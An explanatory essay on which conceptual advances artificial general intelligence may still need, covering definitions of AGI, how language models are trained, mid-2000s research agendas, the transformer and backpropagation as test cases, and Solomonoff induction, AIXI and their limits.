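# Conceptual advances that artificial general intelligence may still need

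## Background: general intelligence, current methods and the research agenda of the mid-2000s

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do, or learn to do, the range of cognitive tasks that people can. Some researchers expect more computing power, more data and better engineering to be enough to get from present systems to AGI. Others think the field also needs conceptual advances, meaning new ideas about how to state or solve a problem. The ideas they have named most often since the mid-2000s fall into three areas. Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification, such as a set of examples or a description. Relational probabilistic reasoning deals with uncertain facts about objects and the relations between them. Reflectivity is a system's ability to represent, reason about, evaluate and change its own reasoning.

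In this debate, "need" can refer to what it takes to build a system that works, or to what it takes to explain why it works, predict what it will do or show that it is safe. The second may require more, or something different. For example, steam engines pumped water out of English mines for a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of their efficiency in 1824.

### Two definitions of AGI

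In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (2007) described the field's ultimate aim as programs that can solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do. This is a standard of performance that leaves open how the program works inside and whether it knows anything about itself.

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) gave a different definition the same year in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an edited collection that applied that name to a scattered body of research. They define an AGI as a system that has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learns to solve new problems that it did not know about when it was created. They preferred this to "human-level intelligence" because human competence varies too much from task to task to set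 a clear standard for a machine that works differently from a human mind.

Suppose a program did every office job as well as the staff but could not learn a new job after its release and gave false accounts of its own methods. It would meet McCarthy's standard for office work, leaving robotics and other work outside the office. But it would lack two essentials of Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, the ability to learn new work and self-understanding. A slow, clumsy system that understood itself and could learn almost anything might meet their definition but fall well short of McCarthy's standard. Someone who adopts the 2007 volume's definition and finds no self-understanding in present systems can therefore call reflectivity missing by definition. Under McCarthy's standard, they would have to show that a system performs worse without it.

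### How current systems work

The leading systems of 2026 start from a large neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first pretrain it. They collect a vast body of text, often with images and other data, and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and gives a probability for each token that might come next. The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. In symbols, it lowers the loss

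L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for all the parameters and xₜ for the token at position t. A network that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Grammar, facts, programming languages and common patterns of argument all help with prediction, and over trillions of tokens the network picks up a good deal of each. No programmer enters them by hand.

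A pretrained network continues text, which may not answer a question well, so developers usually train it next on sample answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model produces several attempts at a task, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. The scorer can run tests on computer code or compare a mathematical result with a known answer. For open-ended requests, the scorer is often another network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Pretraining makes a model's output more like text that people have already written, whereas reinforcement learning can favour solutions that nobody has written, provided the scorer can identify good ones.

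Much of the recent gain comes from models reasoning at length before they answer. The model writes out intermediate steps, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a longer chain gives it more computation and a place to store partial results. Even when developers reward only the final answer, reinforcement learning strengthens the steps that tended to lead to rewarded answers, such as trying a second method or checking a sum.

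The last component is the harness, an ordinary program around the model that supplies its tools, memory and control loop. When the model writes a request to run code or search the web, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The model's parameters normally stay fixed throughout, so anything the system retains from one task to the next is stored in files or in the text of its input. Whether this amounts to learning "new problems" in Goertzel and Pennachin's sense is open to dispute.

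### Conditional probability and first-order logic

The vertical bar in the loss formula marks a conditional probability. P(A | B), the probability of A given B, is the share of the cases with B in which A holds as well:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

Bayesian methods treat learning from evidence as updating probabilities. If 10 of 1,000 people have a disease, a person drawn at random has a 1% chance of being ill. If a test comes out positive for 9 of those 10 and for 99 of the 990 healthy people, a positive result raises that chance to 9 / (9 + 99), or about 8%.

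First-order logic is a language whose statements name objects (Ann, Bob), assert relations between them (Parent(Ann, Bob)), and generalise with "for all" and "there exists". The rule "for all x and y, if x is a parent of y, then x is older than y" covers every family, including those unknown to the person who wrote it, and allows no exceptions. In McCarthy's view, mathematical logic covers all reasoning that is guaranteed to be correct, but leaves out much good reasoning that lacks this guarantee.

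Combining the two is hard, partly because there are so many possibilities to cover. Among 100 people there are 9,900 ordered pairs, so the single relation "x trusts y" yields 9,900 possible facts and 2 to the power 9,900 possible combinations of them, far too many to list in a table with a probability for each. A relational probabilistic model instead needs a few general rules that hold for any number of people, and a method for drawing conclusions from them in reasonable time.

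### What researchers of the mid-2000s thought was missing

McCarthy blamed AI's slow progress on a lack of understanding. In the announcement for a Stanford talk, *The Logical Road to Human Level AI*, McCarthy (2005) pointed out that no existing program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the Web, and that most research relied on formalisms that could not express many facts known to young children. He was much less worried about hardware, writing in 2007 that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them" and that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary.

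McCarthy's example of a missing idea came from the board game Go, which programs then played badly. He thought they lacked a mechanism that people use, which is to divide a position into parts, analyse each part and then work out how the parts interact. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, using neural networks, reinforcement learning and search. Its designers had not programmed any such division into it. McCarthy had already argued, however, that when a computer needs a lot of computation to match people, its designers still do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. By this standard, AlphaGo's success left open whether its designers understood those mechanisms in Go.

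McCarthy's *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a 1996 essay that he republished in 2007, gives a fuller list of missing ideas. It first distinguishes two situations a reasoner can face. In a "bounded informatic situation", a person has decided in advance which phenomena to consider, as astronomers do when they compute an orbit from gravity alone. In the "common sense informatic situation", the relevant facts have not been fixed beforehand. McCarthy illustrated the second with an exam question that asks students to find the height of a building using a barometer. The examiner expects them to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom, but a student might also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the figure. No one could list in advance all the knowledge a grader might need to judge such answers.

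McCarthy drew several requirements from this. The system must handle approximate concepts. Nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, but Hillary and Tenzing clearly climbed it in 1953. The system must also reason nonmonotonically, which means drawing conclusions it may later withdraw. For example, it infers that a bird can fly, then gives this up on learning that the bird is a penguin. It must treat contexts as objects that it can name, enter, leave and discuss from outside, much as a person can discuss the assumptions behind a physics problem. It also needs introspection, at least to judge how well it is using its thinking time, though McCarthy conceded that introspection is irrelevant to many intellectual tasks. The same four ideas already appear in the abstract of a 1998 Stanford University lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, so the list was stable for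 about a decade.

He expected these problems to confront any approach, whether or not it used logic. Up to a point that was right, since a system that answers everyday questions has to cope somehow with vague words and unexpected facts. Language models nevertheless came to do much of this by predicting text, and their developers had no formal theory of context to start from. (The barometer question would be a poor test of them, because so many books and websites repeat the story.)

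Goertzel and Pennachin's volume was more varied, and its contributors presented working designs or mathematical constructions. Pei Wang described NARS, a reasoning system with its own logic and a uniform treatment of uncertainty. The editors presented the Novamente AI Engine, of which they were the chief architects. It combined probabilistic inference with procedure learning and adaptive self-modification. Jürgen Schmidhuber contributed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), written for the collection, divided a mind into five levels, from code up to deliberation. The editors acknowledged that AGI remained mostly unrealised, and the serious estimates they had heard for its arrival ranged from five or ten years to centuries.

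In a published talk, Goertzel (2007) described an AGI as a system that can reflect on itself and learn and adapt creatively. He found "distressingly little research" on such systems, and he attributed this to their being harder to build than narrow AI and harder to analyse mathematically than a completely general intelligence.

The most explicit agenda came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute made developing safe, stable and self-modifying AGI its mission in 2007, and Goertzel was its director of research from that year until 2010. The agenda survives as the Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), whose year is that of a blogger's repost. The latest dated work it mentions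 is from 2006, so the text was probably written early in Goertzel's tenure.

Four of its items matter most here:

- **Reflective decision theory.** Statistical decision theory tells an agent how to choose among actions when it is unsure of their results. The Singularity Institute observed that the theory had little to offer on software that regularly decides to rewrite its own source code in radical ways.
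- **Uncertainty in large, changing knowledge bases.** Exact Bayesian calculation was too slow for the computers of the time. The institute wanted approximations that gained speed without losing too much accuracy, and it named several candidates, among them probabilistic logic networks.
- **Probabilistic evolutionary program learning.** A method of this type draws a batch of candidate programs from a probability distribution, scores them, adjusts the distribution towards the features of the best ones and draws again. Moshe Looks had applied the idea to program learning, but only fairly simple programs were within its reach. The institute wanted to extend it to recursion, in which a program calls itself.
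- **Self-modification driven by probabilistic inference.** Here a program models its own behaviour, reasons about that model under uncertainty and changes its code accordingly. The institute knew of two proprietary designs that used aspects of the idea, Novamente and Self-Aware Systems, and of no general theory.

Steve Omohundro of Self-Aware Systems spoke about self-improving AI at the institute's 2007 conference (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). Much of the interest in self-modification went back to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed an "intelligence explosion." Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, explains this as the idea that a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself.

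"Reflective decision theory" has since acquired another sense. In *Reflective Decision Theory*, on the forum LessWrong, radical_negative_one uses the term for a decision theory whose choices an agent does not regret when it looks back on them. An agent could satisfy that condition without changing its own code.

### How the lists lead to the three areas

The lists use different vocabularies, but their contents overlap.

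| | Program synthesis | Relational probabilistic reasoning | Reflectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Advice that modifies a program's procedures | Common-sense facts about objects and events; conclusions open to withdrawal | Introspection; stepping outside the current context |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Novamente's learning of procedures | NARS; Novamente's probabilistic inference | Gödel machines; self-understanding as part of the definition |
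| Singularity Institute | Probabilistic evolutionary program learning | Uncertainty in large knowledge bases | Reflective decision theory; self-modification of code |

McCarthy fits the first column least well, because his list did not include automatic construction of whole programs. He thought the largest qualitative gap between people and computers was in heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search, and he suggested a language for modifying procedures as one way to supply them. His approximate concepts and formalized contexts have no column of their own, though they are relevant to how any system should represent objects and relations.

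The middle column also doesn't show that the Singularity Institute and McCarthy disagreed about probability. The Singularity Institute started from probability theory and saw the obstacle as the amount of computation required. McCarthy had already argued that probabilities can be confined to a bounded situation, because somebody has to fix the set of possibilities before assigning numbers to them. A faster algorithm would not add a missing possibility, such as the janitor, to that set.

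The areas also differed in purpose, with some meant for building an AGI and others for understanding one. The institute classed program learning and the handling of uncertainty as components that would carry out operations important to any AGI. It wanted reflective decision theory in order to "formally understand self-modifying AGI systems", including their dangers and the ways to keep them safe. Self-modification of code fits both purposes, since the institute listed it among the components and also remarked that no general theory of it existed.

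## What counts as a conceptual advance

AI progress comes not only from conceptual advances but also from scale (more computing power, more data, larger networks), from engineering that makes a known method faster or more reliable, and from combining existing methods. As a rough test, a result did not require a new concept if the researchers of some past year would have reached it with ten times their budget and only the ideas then in print.

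The budget in this test has to be limited, because enough trial and error can replace almost any idea. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) remark in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that with infinite computation to search for good predictors, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Whether a concept is needed therefore depends on how much searching people can do.

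### Four test cases

Backpropagation is the method developers use to find out which way to shift each parameter of a neural network. They could instead nudge one parameter, run the network again and see whether the loss fell, but a network with a million parameters would then need a million extra runs for every step of training. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus. Take a network with two layers and one parameter in each, where a = f(w₁x), y = g(w₂a) and the loss L depends on y:

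∂L/∂w₂ = ∂L/∂y × ∂y/∂w₂

∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂y × ∂y/∂a × ∂a/∂w₁

Both lines begin with ∂L/∂y, so the program computes that factor once and works backwards from the output, reusing earlier results. One backward pass gives the slope for every parameter and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. A tenfold budget could not substitute for a saving of that size, so backpropagation easily passes the test.

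Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish mathematician, published the general method behind backpropagation in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known for neural networks in 1986. Nguyen writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that early neural networks had mixed success and that the approach needed better hardware and large datasets before it took off. In 2012 a network trained by backpropagation on graphics processors won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Neural networks had mostly needed more data and faster chips, though a researcher who saw them losing to other methods in 2005 might reasonably have concluded that they needed a new idea.

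With Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, the theory also came first. A doctor who wants probabilities for every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient needs a table of more than a billion numbers. A Bayesian network draws arrows from each fact to the facts it directly influences, and multiplies small tables together:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ),

where the parents of a fact are those with arrows pointing to it. If no fact has more than three parents, 240 numbers are enough. Pearl and others had worked out what the arrows meant and how to compute with them before the method spread to medical diagnosis and fault-finding. It was a clear conceptual advance, but language models do not use it, so a real advance can turn out to lie off the path to the most capable systems.

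The transformer is a harder case. Older language networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), processed a text one token at a time and kept a running summary. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel and represents each one using a weighted average over the others, a step called attention. Translation systems had used attention alongside the running summary since 2014. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, which used attention without the running summary.

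Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers by training small models of both kinds. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer at an easy target and about 29 times as much at a harder one. They estimate that the gap was 77-fold at the amounts of compute used in 2017, so a tenfold larger budget would not have closed it. Extrapolating to 2023, they credit the switch with a 352-fold gain out of the 3,360-fold improvement they could account for. This is 72% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, which they use because gains multiply. Most of the other changes they tested gave less than a twofold gain. The 2023 figures are uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters.

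By this measure the transformer was a conceptual advance, though people recognised its full importance only later. It performed well at machine translation from the start, but its advantage grows with compute and so looked modest in small experiments. The particular design may also matter less than it seems. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that in computer vision, transformers and the older convolutional networks perform about equally well given the same compute, data and training recipe.

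Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning does less well on the test because its parts were already known. Reinforcement learning was decades old, researchers had shown by 2022 that language models answer better when they write out intermediate steps, and programs that check sums or run code already existed. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 combined these on a large scale. Nobody could have been sure beforehand that rewarding final answers would be enough, and the method depended on pretrained models that already got some answers right, since there is otherwise nothing to reward. But a well-funded group in 2022 could probably have developed it from published ideas.

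People who agree about this history can still disagree about whether AI needs new concepts. Someone who counts every successful combination as a concept will expect many more, while someone who counts only ideas like backpropagation may expect few or none.

### Building and understanding

All four advances helped people build systems, but in deep learning, understanding has lagged behind building. Simon and colleagues write that developers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. Theory may follow, as it did with steam engines. Aircraft built by trial and error also helped to motivate aerodynamics, which later improved aircraft.

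Theory has already helped in a few places. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. With standard settings, the best rate falls as a network gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again at each size. Theorists studying networks of infinite width found a way to scale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can then find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

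Nguyen divides rigour in AI into conceptual rigour (clear terms), epistemic rigour (established scientific understanding) and operational rigour (reliable performance in use). In his account, deep learning relies on operational rigour instead of understanding, because developers can measure a system against a benchmark and improve its score without knowing why it works. By contrast, programmers of older symbolic AI could trace every step, but their programs broke down outside narrow settings.

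Nguyen thinks AGI might arrive through this kind of measured improvement, without a rigorous theory of intelligence. But he puts theory first for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the values and aims people intend. A good benchmark score does not establish that a system will keep its intended objectives outside its training conditions. If he is right, people could build an AGI without a missing concept but still need that concept to trust it.

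### Does intelligence have a compact theory?

There may be no deep concept left to find if intelligence is a collection of unrelated tricks. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) defines the intelligibility of intelligence as the extent to which efficient algorithms for it follow from simple general principles, as in physics. At one end of the range is McCarthy, who estimated that human-level AI might take 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. At the other end, the paper cites the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby for the view that the mind is a "swiss army knife" of special-purpose solutions.

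One argument for McCarthy's side is that a general learner can be very simple. Universal induction, an ideal method that weighs every program that fits the data, takes fewer than 100 lines of Python to write. But it needs infinite computing power, and Salamon and colleagues accepted that this example doesn't show that any efficient general learner exists, let alone a simple one.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, seem to imply the opposite. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of them by counting. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and a learner has seen it map 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. Most people would guess that it also maps 0 to itself. But 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, and 19¹⁵ of them give each possible answer for 0, so if all functions are equally likely,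 every guess has a 1 in 19 chance of being right. In general, with n inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit, and they divide equally among the k answers at any unseen input.

Experience of earlier problems does not help, because guessing the next problem from past ones is the same kind of learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature computes one fixed function and survives a day only if it gives the right answer. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. A learner therefore has to start with an inductive bias, a preference for some explanations over others that fit the same data. Ebtekar and colleagues favour a bias towards short programs.

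The theorems do not show that general intelligence is impossible, because the real world is not a random draw from all possible functions. Salamon and colleagues concluded that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must share some regularity that it can use. Simon and colleagues give examples of such regularities, such as word frequencies following a similar law across many languages, and images and sounds having similar statistics at different scales.

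Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, draw the stronger conclusion that a system which spreads finite resources over every possible task will lose to one that specialises. They also argue that human intelligence is not general. They report an objection from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk that the brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. This is a good argument against a machine that masters everything computable, but a much weaker one against a machine that can learn what people can learn. In that second case, their main complaint is that "general" is the wrong word.

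Salamon and colleagues also considered Blum's 1967 speedup theorem. It is usually stated as showing that some problems have no fastest program, because any program that solves them can be replaced by one that is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. They drew a different lesson from Blum's work, that no general procedure can speed up every computation. There may then be physical processes that nobody can predict faster than they happen. That would limit what any intelligence could foresee, but it does not bear on whether the design of an intelligence is simple.

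They also cited studies that found a correlation between brain size and intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. If intelligence rests on a general design, evolution should be able to increase it by adding more of the same brain tissue, much as engineers speed up a parallel computer by adding circuits, whereas if it consists of separate tricks, more tissue should not help without new tricks. The correlation is weak support for a general design, since bigger brains may also be wired differently, and an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's.

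Salamon and colleagues also put some weight on convergent evolution. Complex learning arose separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates, and octopuses and their relatives, which suggests that it evolves fairly easily once a simple nervous system exists. The nervous system itself may have been an unlikely accident. The evidence from human abilities was mixed, because people are excellent at seeing and navigating but poor at long mental arithmetic, as one would expect if they relied on specialised abilities instead of a general one. The history of AI was also mixed, since it includes both general ideas such as Bayesian networks and special tricks such as Google's PageRank. They concluded that the evidence "weakly" favoured intelligibility and called it extremely preliminary.

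### What they expected and what happened

Salamon and colleagues expected that if intelligence is intelligible, human-level AI would come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning. They thought people might then be able to design systems transparent enough to be shown to be safe, and that progress beyond the human level might be sudden. If intelligence is not intelligible, they expected gradual development, black-box technology and systems too complicated for proofs or advance control.

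So far, events look more like the unintelligible case. Capability grew in public view over more than a decade. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that, over ten years, training compute grew about ten-million-fold and better algorithms made that compute more than ten thousand times as effective. Developers can inspect every parameter of the resulting systems, but Nguyen notes that they often cannot tell whether a given behaviour comes from individual neurons, the training data, the training process or a mixture of these. Whether progress beyond the human level will be sudden remains unsettled.

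This does not settle the matter against intelligibility, because Salamon and colleagues combined two questions that turned out to be separate: whether the method for making an intelligent system is simple, and whether the system itself is easy to understand. The method for producing a language model is fairly simple, and adding more of the same units improves the result, which is what they expected of brains if intelligence is intelligible. But the trained model is very hard to understand, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers.

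Nguyen warns that the computations inside these networks may have no description short enough for people to grasp. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concedes that this may be true of ChatGPT but argues that people can understand intelligence itself. Yudkowsky and Soares note that scientists once thought chemistry could never explain life. They also argue that some common mechanism must lie behind chipping handaxes and designing nuclear reactors, because much the same genes gave people the brains to do first one and later the other. That is good evidence for a general mechanism, but the mechanism could still be too complicated for a short theory.

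Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, looks to physics for such a theory and gives an example of what it can explain. Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, and it gets stuck if it reaches a point where every small change would increase the loss. With a billion parameters, such points are extremely unlikely except where the loss is already close to its lowest. Elsewhere, some change will nearly always reduce the loss, which may be why large networks train successfully at all.

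Scaling laws, the regular patterns in how loss falls as models, datasets and compute grow, are a harder challenge. Researchers discovered them by measurement, and Ganguli writes that a theoretical explanation of how language models improve with data emerged only recently. For Simon and colleagues, a decisive test of any theory of these laws would be to calculate, before anyone trains the models, how steeply loss will fall. They know of no framework that can do this reliably in realistic settings.

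## The theory of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power

In the mid-2000s there was one theory that derived intelligence from a few simple principles, but it assumed unlimited computing power. It has three parts: a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, an agent named AIXI that Marcus Hutter developed from 2000 onwards using that method, and a measure of intelligence that Hutter published with Shane Legg in 2007.

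In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that unlimited computing power would not make AI trivial. A program could play perfect chess by trying every line of play, but driving a car or surviving in nature would still be hard because nobody has defined these problems exactly. He suggested AIXI as a mathematical definition of the AI problem, in an attempt to understand intelligence before building it.

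### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff's learner sees the start of a sequence and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. Its hypotheses are all the programs for a universal machine, a computer that can run any program that any other computer can. Each program is a string of 0s and 1s, and its weight is 2 to the power of minus its length, so every extra bit halves the weight. These weights make up the learner's prior, the probabilities it starts from before it has seen any data. The probability of a sequence x is the total weight of the programs that print it:

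M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. M(x) is also the chance that the machine prints x first when coin tosses supply its program, since any particular string of 10 bits comes up once in 2¹⁰ tries. The learner then predicts by conditional probability:

P(next symbol is a | x) = M(xa) / M(x).

In effect, it discards every program that disagrees with the data and averages the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

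Suppose the data so far are 01010101 and only two programs fit them. A 10-bit program predicts that the next symbol is 0, and a 20-bit program predicts 1. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻²⁰, so the shorter program has 1,024 times the weight. The learner gives 0 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If the next symbol is 1, the learner discards the short program and gives all the weight to the long one. In the full theory, infinitely many programs fit any data, and many long programs can together outweigh a short one. In this example, 1,024 programs of 20 bits, all predicting 1, would match the weight of the 10-bit program.

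The preference for short programs is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the data. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, using the rule 2k for the number in place k. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. In Solomonoff's method, the preference for short programs is the inductive bias that decides between the two rules.

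If the 10-bit program produces the sequence and the learner always guesses the symbol it finds more probable, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2⁻¹⁰, because the true program always fits the sequence. The weight can therefore be halved at most 10 times.

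Solomonoff proved a similar bound for sources that involve chance, such as a biased coin:

Σₜ E[ Σₐ (M(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

Here μ gives the true probabilities, and E is the average over the sequences the source might produce. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. The left side adds up squared errors over an infinite future and the right side is a fixed number, so the errors must shrink towards zero. If the shortest program is 10 bits long, the bound is about 6.9. *The New AI*, an essay by Jürgen Schmidhuber, reports Hutter's further result that the learner's errors are essentially bounded by those of any other predictor, including one that knows the true probabilities.

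These guarantees are strongest for simple sources. Hutter's paper *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* uses Solomonoff's bound to justify applying the method to long sequences of low complexity. If the shortest program for a source is a million bits long, the upper bound from the halving argument is a million mistakes.

### From prediction to action

Hutter extended the method to an agent whose choices affect what it sees next. In each cycle the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ, then AIXI is the policy that maximises

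Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Before each action, AIXI uses its history to update the weight it gives each possible environment, considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to show why it has to look ahead. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward at once, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down and collects a much larger one. An agent that maximises only its next reward never climbs, but AIXI does once its history makes the slide's rules probable enough.

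Hutter claimed strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

### A measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is the sum that AIXI maximises:

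Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

with the total reward in each environment capped at 1. AIXI therefore has the highest possible score by construction. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low, because chess is one environment with a small weight. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions paid off after which observations scores higher, since nearly every environment has some regularity that such a table can exploit. Legg and Hutter were unsure about people. Much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, so people might not score especially high.

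The measure rewards sensible choices more than lucky ones. In one example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player will keep answering "Yes", unaware that the questioner plans to shoot anyone who does so in round 13. A player too dull to notice the pattern might survive. Because the measure gives more weight to simple environments, using Occam's razor raises a player's score on average, even though it sometimes fails.

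Like McCarthy's standard, this defines intelligence by performance and doesn't require self-understanding. The agent does have to learn, because it isn't told which environment it is in. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. The objection has some force, because the error bounds show that the learner does well if the world has a short description but give no reason to expect that it has one.

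### Computation

No computer can calculate M(x) exactly. A program that has printed nothing for an hour may be about to print the next symbol or may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which. A computer can raise its estimate of M(x) as it finds more programs that fit, but it cannot calculate how much weight is still missing. The measure of intelligence has the same problem, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this made it hard to turn into a practical test.

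Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which he proved to be at least as intelligent, in a formal sense, as any agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per cycle. AIXItl's computing time is on the order of t × 2^l. For 300-bit programs, about as long as a short line of text, 2^l is roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hutter also published a method that solves any well-defined problem in at most five times the shortest provable running time plus a constant, but Salamon and colleagues describe that constant as impractically large.

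Legg and Hutter replied that efficiency does not belong in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent for having a smaller brain. That is a fair defence of the definition, but a builder's main difficulty is finding a good hypothesis among an enormous number of bad ones in limited time, which is also the central problem of program synthesis. Levin search, an early general method for this problem, divides running time among programs according to their length. A limited learner also doesn't know what its own hypotheses predict until it runs them, and this logical uncertainty is a problem for theories of reflectivity.

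### The choice of machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. A program that takes 10 bits on one machine may take 20 on another with different basic instructions, and a 20-bit program may shrink to 10. In the worked example, this change would reverse the odds and give the prediction of 1 a probability of 99.9%.

A poor choice of universal machine does limited harm to prediction, and the learner eventually overcomes it with enough data. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines adds at most a constant to every program length and to the bound on errors.

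An agent may never collect those data, because its own actions determine what it sees. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this with a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, however foolish, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. On a suitably chosen universal machine, this environment has a very short program and therefore a large prior weight. While the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture of environments make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. If the punishing environment has 99% of the weight and the highest possible reward is 1, deviating is worth at most 0.01, and AIXI will follow the foolish policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

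For example, a policy that correctly predicts every third bit of a sequence and gets the others wrong earns an average reward of 1/3. AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior would follow that policy forever, although random guessing would earn 1/2.

Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime. The machine reads a string of random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. Averaged over all strings, every action has the same expected result, so AIXI has no reason to prefer any of them. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops the computable AIXItl from acting.

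Scores on the intelligence measure also depend on the choice of machine. An AIXI built on one machine can score almost as low as possible when another machine sets the weights, and for some machines the policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as possible. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this dependence in 2007 but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They deliberately used unnatural machines, and a natural one might avoid the problem, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One attempt looked for the machines that other machines can imitate with the shortest programs, but failed because the probabilities it needed do not exist.

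Forcing the agent to explore helps. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp approaches the best achievable reward on average, whichever machine is used. However, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap, because the best achievable reward there may be very low.

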